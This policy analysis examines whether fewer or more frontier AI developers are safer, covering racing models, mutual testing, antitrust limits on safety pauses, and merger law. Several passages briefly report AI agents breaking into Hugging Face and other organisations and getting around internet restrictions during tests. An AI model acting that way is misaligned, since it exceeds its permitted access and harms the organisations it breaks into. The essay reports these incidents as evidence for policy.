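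This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, which finds that the teams in its model are safest when they know least about each other. But those teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond later, so learning that a rival is close only leads them to take fewer precautions. If firms can see each other pause, each has a reason to pause too. Governments should therefore prioritize making pauses visible over publishing who is ahead.

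Developers can also pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let safety knowledge advance at a fixed speed g, as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. Disaster can happen only while AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Two firms that start level with it do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if:

Effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × a

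Here a is how fast both firms' profits grow when both race, and the effective hazard summarises the danger they would then face. If safety knowledge advances at 60% of full speed and racing adds 5% a year to profits, pacing is better for both firms when the effective hazard is at least 2% a year. Pacing also requires each firm to resist the temptation to get ahead while the other holds back. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations and trust.

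Hidden models make restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Anthropic's encryption attack, which used unreleased models, shows that this is a practical problem. Inspecting the models developers use internally might do as much for safety as a merger between two developers.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. In a race to deploy AGI, a disaster with probability p and cost D would hit the leader and the follower alike. When a competitor compares leading with following, the expected cost cancels out:

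(value of leading − p × D) − (value of following − p × D) = value of leading − value of following

A greater danger therefore does not deter the competitors, and Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow them either. This follows if waiting cannot prevent the disaster because someone else will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, waiting can help because the rival may wait too. So the danger of having several developers depends heavily on whether one company's restraint changes what the others do.

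### What rivals contribute to safety

Nobody knows how to make very advanced AI reliably safe, so it helps if several groups try different methods. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from people's judgments of its behaviour, which later became standard for chatbots. Anthropic then developed a method that relies more on written principles and on AI's own judgments. A single company could also fund several approaches, but the same managers would decide which to abandon. Other developers benefit from this variety only if companies publish what they learn, and a company in a close race may keep a safety method to itself if the method also makes models more useful.

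Developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse than its own models. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, in up to 70% of cases on one test, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company had built its tests around problems it already worried about, so the other's tests could reveal problems it had not tested for.

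Competing developers have the expertise and the motive to find flaws in each other's models, but they also have reasons to exaggerate those flaws and to deny rivals access to their best models. Mutual testing doesn't require commercial competition. In 1952 the United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two later reviewed each other's designs. Having two laboratories doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with 2.5 times the expected force because, as Polborn recounts, its designers had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert.

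Regulators benefit from having developers to compare. Suppose a developer's failure rate on a safety test is:

Failure rate = difficulty of the problem + the developer's own carelessness

A regulator overseeing two developers can compare their rates to see which has been more careless. With only one developer, the regulator sees just the total, and the company can always say that the problem is hard. The economist Andrei Shleifer proposed regulating monopolies by this kind of comparison in 1985 and called it yardstick competition. It also works for deadlines and costs. If one developer says that a test would take a year and another has already finished it in a month, the regulator can ask the first why it needs so much longer.

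Test results also contain random error. If each developer's result has an error variance of σ², comparing one developer with the average of the others gives a variance of:

σ² × n/(n − 1)

One way to judge how careful a developer is is to compare it with the average of the others. If developers' levels of care vary independently with variance σ², the difference between one developer and that average has a variance of 2σ² with two developers, 1.5σ² with three and 1.25σ² with five. The third developer helps noticeably, partly because it can show which of the other two is unusual, but the fifth adds little. The comparison cannot reveal a mistake they all make, because if every developer skips the same test, they will all look equally careful.

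Having several developers also means that safety doesn't depend on one company's judgment. A researcher whose managers dismiss a warning can leave for a competitor, which can then investigate the problem in its own models. But a competitor can't stop a careless developer from going ahead. It can produce evidence, but someone with authority over that developer has to act on it.

### Another project is another chance of disaster

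These benefits have to be large to outweigh the risk that each new project adds. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 10% with two developers, 14% with three and 23% with five. To keep the total at 5% with five developers, mutual testing and shared research would have to cut each developer's risk by about four fifths, to roughly 1%, which is a lot to expect.

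Developers' risks are unlikely to be independent, because the developers use similar training methods. Suppose a sole developer's 5% risk consists of a 4% chance that the common method fails and a 1% chance that the company makes a mistake. With five developers, the total is about 9%, rather than the 23% it would be if their risks were independent. Having a second method could also reduce the 4%, if someone discovers in time that the common one doesn't work.

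The calculation also assumes that every project continues until it has had its full chance to fail. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the first success ends the race, so the losing teams add no direct risk, though they affect how careful the winner is. That assumption would be realistic if the first developer to build very powerful AI could prevent accidents elsewhere. If many companies instead go on developing and running such systems for years, the repeated chances of failure matter more, because hidden errors in separate companies' systems would be a continuing danger even if nobody was in a hurry.

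### What people and companies have done

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants race by repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

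The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

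The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals. It can't show whether five rivals are worse than two, because every race had two players. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the catastrophe in most of the models would hit everyone.

Companies have behaved similarly in some respects. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests and moved resources away from planned products to catch up. This shows pressure to go faster, but not that OpenAI cut its safety work. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it need not pause if it lacks a significant lead. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The new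 policy closely resembles the model in which the leader's safety depends on its lead.

The pauses later in 2026 fit the theoretical models less well, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waited for a rule that bound its competitors. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It stopped more training in September, when another agent got around its internet restrictions, and shelved a model planned for October. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

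A likely reason for the pauses is that another break-in could have led to lawsuits against the companies and driven customers away, so competition may even have encouraged them to pause. The catastrophe in the models destroys every company's business at once, so no customer can punish the company responsible. The pauses are some evidence against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not slow anyone, but they were too short to show that a company would give up a year's lead.

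In Gan's calibration, if one of three developers slows to the jointly best pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring.

The summer's accidents support both sides of the argument about whether having more developers is safer. Two leading developers had similar failures within months of each other, which is what one would expect if each additional project adds another chance of an accident. But Hugging Face disclosed that it had been broken into before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face also used another developer's model to analyse the attack. If OpenAI had been the only developer, Hugging Face might have had to ask it for help with the investigation.

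### Racing between countries

A government can reduce the number of developers at home but not abroad. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with enmity (e) at 0.5, maximum capability (μ) at 1 and every team's capability known, a merger that leaves two developers instead of three lowers the risk of disaster from 53% to 42%. If there are also two foreign developers, the same merger leaves four instead of five and lowers the risk only from 67% to 61%. Enmity is probably greater between rival countries than between companies in one country, which would make the remaining race more dangerous.

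Fear of a foreign rival can start a race even if the rival is not racing. The American scientists who built the atomic bomb began because they feared a German one. Some of them worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, as saying that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the destruction of humanity. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later wrote that a similar worry had contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. By late 1944 the Americans knew that Germany was not close to having a bomb, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason.

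Foreign competition weakens the safety argument for a domestic merger, but it also weakens the argument that a country must not slow down. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier by about four to six months, so the United States could probably pause for two months without losing its lead. It might lose its lead if it paused for a year, unless China slowed down as well. Domestic companies could therefore use part of their lead for safety work without an agreement between governments, but they would have far less time than the 51 extra months in Gan's example.

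### Which dangers call for fewer developers

The case for fewer developers is strongest for a disaster that would harm everyone, not just the developer responsible, and that becomes more likely when AI advances faster than safety knowledge. Loss of control over very capable AI is the main example. The number of close rivals matters more here than the total number of developers, since a company two years behind puts little pressure on the leader. Having fewer projects also reduces the risk of serious accidents that could happen separately at each company, such as a dangerous model escaping from a badly secured test.

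Having several developers rather than one makes it easier to find flaws that an outside expert can detect, notice that a common safety method does not work, and expose a company that falls below its competitors' standards. It also helps prevent accidents with an identifiable victim, because customers can switch away from the developer at fault. Two or three developers provide most of these benefits if they use different methods and give each other and regulators real access to their models.

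Having a single developer would end the domestic race, but that developer would still weigh the danger against its own profits without counting everyone else's losses. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a monopolist keeps advancing until the added risk outweighs the added profit. Having a single developer would also prevent developers from being compared and from testing each other's systems, and it would bring the dangers of concentrated power. Safety alone might justify it if the chance of catastrophe from racing were close to 75% and there were no other way to restrain competitors.

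At lower levels of risk, safety is a weak reason for a government to create a monopoly. It is a better reason not to subsidise a fourth or fifth company that would compete mainly on speed, though a public developer that put safety first could still be worth funding. If three developers are already competing closely, slowing all of them or reducing the gains from being first could make development safer while leaving each able to check the others.

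## Can developers coordinate on safety without forming a cartel?

Developers could remove much of the danger of racing by agreeing to a common rule on speed. But competitors who agree to supply less usually form a cartel, and competition law exists largely to prevent cartels. The same agreement can be both a safety measure and a cartel. For example, if developers agree to take six extra months for safety research, none of them has to fear a rival's better model during that time.

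In the Cournot example with three developers, each earns 300. If they agreed to supply only what a monopolist would, the price would rise from 40 to 60 and each would earn about 433, while customers would lose 1,000. The HHI would not change, because there would still be three equal developers. Slowing research would also save money. A developer that trains a new model every nine months instead of every six pays for a third fewer models a year, which would help a company with losses like OpenAI's. Developers could therefore want a joint slowdown even if they thought AI was perfectly safe.

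### Three kinds of cooperation under American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels since 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without requiring proof of harm. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. Victims of an illegal agreement can usually sue for three times their losses. A company that slows down alone does not violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement.

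Sharing information about threats carries the least legal risk. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted such sharing from antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant AI research. But the act is an unreliable basis for long-term cooperation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in February 2026 Congress extended it only until the end of September. Felstead also describes some sharing that already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a voluntary information-sharing arrangement,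 whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Agreeing on test standards is usually lawful too, since each developer can still release what it likes. The danger is that members will design a standard to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model electrical code, and won by 394 votes to 390. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but in 1988 the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law.

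A standard for AI could exclude competitors in a similar way. If it required developers to be able to shut down any model they had released, no open-weight model could pass, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways of shutting their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But companies that compete with open-weight models should not decide among themselves whether to adopt such a rule.

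Agreeing on a pace of development is much riskier. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily treat it as a restriction of output. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers defending a joint pause would make a similar argument. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, concludes that safety arguments would probably fail if a court classed the pause as a naked restriction of output. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

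Developers can also watch each other and slow down separately. The visible pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model would be lawful if each company decided for itself. But a public offer to slow down if others do may count as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher, after its chief executive used an investor call to describe how he would end a price war with the company's only rival. Felstead raises a related doubt about OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the other project's consent to assist it, and that could make the arrangement an agreement under antitrust law.

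Developers that coordinate risk being sued. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit accusing leading developers of coordinating to slow AI development.

### Felstead's remedies

Felstead proposes two changes to the law. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he would add an exception for restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. These restrictions would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also exempt the sharing of information about AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for information about cyberattacks.

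Two other remedies need no new law. The Justice Department and the FTC could update the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, voted against withdrawing them. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would object to a planned collaboration.

Guidance and letters are quicker than legislation, but they only describe what the agencies intend to do. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as Mondaq points out, although a court may find the guidance persuasive. Guidance and letters are probably enough protection for sharing threat information and agreeing on tests, which are likely to be lawful already, but they would be a weak basis for a joint pause that could cost customers billions.

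Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, given the 1978 engineers' case. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not name them, so their answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

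### Amodei's proposal and the reaction

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Holland & Knight's guide, his two main reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of AI and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wanted independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, to work inside developers with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.

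Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on checkpoints. For instance, once a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it met specified safety requirements before training the model further or releasing it. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI. Eventually, an agreement with inspections would include undemocratic governments. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging, and will require government support", possibly including antitrust waivers.

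WLRN reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with his call for a slower pace, while President Trump dismissed it. Developers were less united about the law. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quoted OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Both accounts can be true, since talks about safety practices need less legal protection than an agreement on speed.

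Antitrust officials were sceptical. Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", or keeping challengers out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law did not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, so nobody needed an exemption. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. None of them offered developers a lawful way to agree to slow down. An American exemption would also not protect developers abroad. The European Union's antitrust chief thinks competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

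On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Because it sets no limit on speed, it raises fewer antitrust problems than Amodei's checkpoints, but in Gan's model audits alone leave most of the danger in place.

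### The Banks-Schiff bill

On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a narrower exemption. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. One target is distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training a cheaper model on its answers.

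But the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers much more than espionage. It exempts sharing information about several dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and AI that improves itself. It also exempts agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, if their exclusive purpose is to reduce those dangers. An earlier version, printed ten days before in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), only allowed companies to exchange information and assistance for coordinating such delays, not to enter into agreements.

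Before a joint delay begins, the companies must notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the danger and the planned restriction, but they do not need approval. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purposes played at most an insubstantial part. That could be hard for a developer that also saves billions by training less. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies cannot prove both points, or if the agreement is likely to increase AI security risks overall.

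The bill also states that its exemption for sharing information does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets or exchanging prices. It contains no such statement about agreed delays. A court might still find that price fixing served another purpose and so was not exempt, but Congress could easily make the ban explicit.

The bill's fate was still undecided in November. Banks and Schiff had filed the earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the final text, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. If the final text leaves out the exemption, the sponsors will probably have to start again after the current Congress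 ends in January 2027.

### Who gains from safety rules?

David Sacks has said that a joint slowdown would create a cartel. He also called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, which is regulation that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They instead propose a structure for safety talks that can serve until Washington provides real leadership.

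Audits and licences can burden small companies more than large ones because much of their cost is fixed. An audit that cost $20 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. A waiting period can be even harder on a newcomer, which may have nothing else to sell while it waits, whereas an established developer can sell its existing models.

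In the Cournot example, free entry brings in seven developers, each of which just covers its training cost of 100. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer another 50. Only five can then survive, the price rises from 30 to about 33.3, and each survivor's profit rises from zero to about 28. So a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also drives out some of its rivals.

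The rule can still be worth having even though the surviving developers profit from it. Customers lose more than developers gain, and the net cost to society is about 89. If the rule lowers by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would cost 10,000, it prevents an expected loss of 100, which is more than it costs. Everyone exposed to the disaster benefits, including customers of the developers that closed. But because the surviving developers profit, they might prefer a more expensive rule than safety requires, which is a good reason to check their claims about risk and cost.

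Rules can also spare companies that pose little danger. The proposed FRONTIER Act would base duties on what a system can do and give the lightest ones to companies that only use other developers' tools (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lawfare notes that Amodei also wants lighter rules for small companies behind the frontier. A small company that reaches the frontier could have a model as dangerous as a large company's, so the government could pay for part of its first audits instead of excusing it from them.

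### Telling safety coordination from collusion

Six features make it harder to turn a safety agreement into a cartel. The table compares them with the Banks-Schiff bill.

| Feature | What it does | Banks-Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| Government presence | Officials can stop talks that stray into business | Notice in advance, but no approval or attendance |
| Published terms | Customers and rivals can object | Notices stay secret |
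| Limited subject | The agreement covers only a specific danger | Yes, though the list of dangers is broad |
| End date | Developers have to justify the limit again | None |
| Open membership | Smaller developers can join on the same terms | No rule |
| No exchange of prices or plans | Developers cannot coordinate their sales | Mentions prices and costs, but only for information sharing |

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, contains a stricter model. It protects companies that join certain voluntary agreements sponsored by the government. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, officials oversee the meetings, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let makers and distributors of medical supplies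 coordinate during the pandemic. The law is meant for defence and emergency preparedness and may not cover a slowdown in AI, but Congress could copy its safeguards.

Publishing an agreement in full could be dangerous if it responded to a flaw that developers had not yet fixed. Officials could publish the length of the pause and who had joined, and withhold the technical details until the flaw was fixed. A ban on exchanging plans is harder to reconcile with an agreement on pace, because a promise not to train a model before June reveals something about when it will be ready. Developers could instead report to the government or to independent evaluators, who would tell the other developers only whether someone had reached a checkpoint.

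Checkpoints also resemble a cartel's quotas less than fixed dates do. A fixed date makes every developer wait, however careful it has been. With checkpoints, a developer that meets the safety requirements early can go ahead, so it still has a reason to compete by doing the safety work faster and better.

Developers that stay outside a safety agreement could take customers from members that slow down. Members might then want to punish the outsiders, for example by refusing to rent them computing power. Only the government should have the authority to punish them, because companies that can punish outsiders for competing have the power of a cartel, whatever their original purpose.

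Agency guidance is therefore a sensible first step for sharing threat information and agreeing on tests. A common pace for developers should be set by a public rule or allowed under an exemption that requires officials to approve each agreement. The Banks-Schiff bill could safely cover joint delays only if it required approval instead of notice, along with an end date, open membership and published terms.

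## On what grounds does the law already limit concentration?

Legislatures have limited concentration many times, usually with a different kind of law for each harm. Merger law lets authorities block purchases that would weaken competition. American broadcasting and banking laws set numerical caps for reasons other than price. Financial supervisors can inspect a cloud company that many banks use, but they cannot make it smaller. Several of these laws already apply to frontier developers, though nobody wrote them with those developers in mind.

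### Reviewing mergers one by one

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law since 1914, prohibits buying shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The government therefore only has to show that harm is likely. Under guidelines from 2023, which the Trump administration kept, the Justice Department and the FTC presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption.

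If firms with shares a and b merge, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the index, so:

Rise in HHI = 2ab

A developer with 40% of sales could buy a rival with 1% and raise the HHI by only 80. That rival might be the start-up most likely to catch up. The guidelines also cover the loss of a potential competitor, but the agencies then have to prove harm without this presumption.

The European Commission can block a merger that would "significantly impede effective competition". On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking, the hotel website, from buying the flight agency eTraveli. Booking had 60% to 70% of hotel sales through online agencies, and the Commission feared that eTraveli's flight customers would strengthen that position, according to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*. The court accepted that a market share increase of "a few tenths of a per cent"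 can be enough to block a merger, because the harm is that competition stays weak. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, calls the limits on this reasoning narrow and notes that Booking can still appeal. If the ruling stands, a dominant developer that bought a popular coding tool could face the same objection, even if the toolmaker trained no models.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) assesses whether a merger would cause a "substantial lessening of competition". It can act even when a buyer gains only "material influence" over another company's policy, which a minority shareholder may have.

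### How AI deals escape review

Authorities usually use the companies' size to decide which mergers to review. Under the EU's main test, the companies need combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and at least two of them need more than €250 million each within the EU. A start-up that has spent three years training a model may have almost no sales, so its purchase may not meet this test. The United States relies more on the value of the deal. In 2026 buyers generally have to report purchases above $133.9 million, and US agencies can challenge smaller ones too.

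Partnerships can escape merger review because the investor does not gain control of the developer. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review because Anthropic's British sales were too small, and that Google's did not qualify because Google had no material influence over Anthropic. In 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Anthropic has since grown so much that low sales would probably not exempt a new deal.

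American filing rules do not cover purchases of non-voting shares, the kind that Anthropic's business partners mainly hold. Section 7 applies to shares of any kind, so the agencies could still sue over such a purchase, but they might have to learn about it from the press. According to National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026), the agencies asked in March 2026 whether to change the reporting thresholds and the exemptions for minority stakes, and expected to decide their next steps by the end of the year.

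Hiring a company's whole team can count as a merger even if the buyer doesn't acquire the company. Both the CMA and the European Commission concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because Microsoft took over the staff and know-how that made Inflection a competitor. The CMA cleared the deal. Germany's competition authority also considered it a merger, but neither it nor the Commission had jurisdiction to review it. Inflection did too little business in Germany, and seven countries withdrew their requests for a Commission investigation after losing the legal basis for them.

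### The Run:ai case

The seven countries had relied on Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer a merger to the Commission even if it falls below the EU thresholds. The Commission had encouraged national authorities to refer deals they could not review themselves, and had used one such referral to block the gene-sequencing company Illumina from buying Grail, which develops cancer tests. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not use Article 22 for deals below both EU and national thresholds, as A&O Shearman's *Illumina/GRAIL* explains.

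Some countries can "call in" a deal, or demand notification of it, even if it falls below their usual thresholds. Italy did this when Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among AI chips. The price was $700 million, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition*, but the Commission described Run:ai's revenue as negligible. Italy referred the deal to the Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October 2024 and approved the purchase that December.

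Nvidia nevertheless asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept the referral (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). It argued that Italy's powers were "loosely defined" and discretionary, and that using them for a referral breached the principles of legal certainty and equal treatment (CNA, *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*). Nine European countries joined the case in support of the Commission (Boyce and Crofts, *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*, 2025).

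At the hearing in March 2026, judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The case was apparently still undecided that autumn. No judgment appears in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026) or in National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) for September and October, although the brief covers the same court's Booking ruling.

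The judgment cannot undo Nvidia's purchase, but it will affect who reviews future small AI deals. If Nvidia wins, several national authorities might have to review the same deal at different times, a prospect an Irish official called a "huge headache" (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). If the Commission wins, countries with call-in powers can keep referring such deals to it. Possibly because of this uncertainty, the Commission had accepted no further referrals of this kind since Run:ai, according to Weil's *Catch Me If You Can Part II*.

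National authorities have meanwhile sought more power. In June 2026, all 27 EU competition authorities and the Commission endorsed call-in powers, provided they have clear time limits. Nine EU countries have such powers and twelve more are considering them, according to CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms*.

Authorities can also treat a completed purchase as an abuse if the buyer already dominates its market. In 2025 France fined Doctolib, a medical booking service, €50,000 for a purchase it made in 2018. But delay makes intervention harder. Weil reports that the Commission refused one referral in 2026 because the companies had completed most of the deal a year earlier.

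### Growth without mergers

Merger law does not restrict growth like Anthropic's, which has come mostly from winning customers. In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals, but a company may lawfully gain one by offering a better product.

European law similarly prohibits the abuse of a dominant position but not dominance itself. Under guidelines the Commission adopted in September 2026, a market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally evidence of dominance, while dominance is unlikely below 40%. According to National Law Review, the guidelines also cover refusing access and favouring one's own products. A dominant developer that cut off a toolmaker to promote its own tool could therefore break the law. The Commission would first have to show that the developer's position was lasting, which is difficult while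 the lead changes so often.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can order a company to sell part of its business without proving misconduct, if a market investigation finds that features of the market harm competition. In 2009 its predecessor ordered BAA, which also owned Heathrow, to sell Gatwick and Stansted airports. An AI developer whose products all run on the same model would be much harder to divide than BAA, which could sell whole airports.

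The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that run large platforms through which businesses reach users. For example, they must let users transfer their data and must not favour their own services in search rankings. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if its market value is at least €75 billion and one of its platform services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. In July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's challenges to its status as a gatekeeper, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2026).

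The act applies only to listed types of service, including search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing. ChatGPT might qualify as a search engine or a virtual assistant. A model that a developer sells to other companies through a programming interface fits none of the categories, so covering it would take new legislation.

Britain's version is more flexible. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in any digital activity where the company has substantial and entrenched power, provided its sales exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. The first companies to receive it, in October 2025, were Google for general search and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2025). The CMA excluded Google's Gemini assistant but said it would keep that exclusion under review. At their third-quarter sales rates,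 OpenAI and Anthropic would both pass the worldwide sales test, but the CMA would still have to show that their power was entrenched.

### Media plurality

Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, ministers can intervene in a merger to protect the plurality of the media. When Rupert Murdoch's Fox tried to buy the rest of the broadcaster Sky in 2016, the European Commission found no competition problem. But the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the purchase would give the Murdoch family too much control over British news. It based this partly on how many people used the family's television, radio, newspaper and online news. The government was willing to approve the purchase only if Sky News went to a different owner. Comcast eventually outbid Fox.

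These rules apply to media companies, and an AI developer is not obviously one. But ministers can add a new public-interest ground by order, if Parliament approves. Britain could therefore include plurality among AI models in merger review without a new act. Ministers can also use this power to allow concentration. In 2008 they added financial stability as a ground and used it to let Lloyds buy HBOS, a failing rival bank, despite competition concerns. A future government might similarly let a rival buy a failing AI developer.

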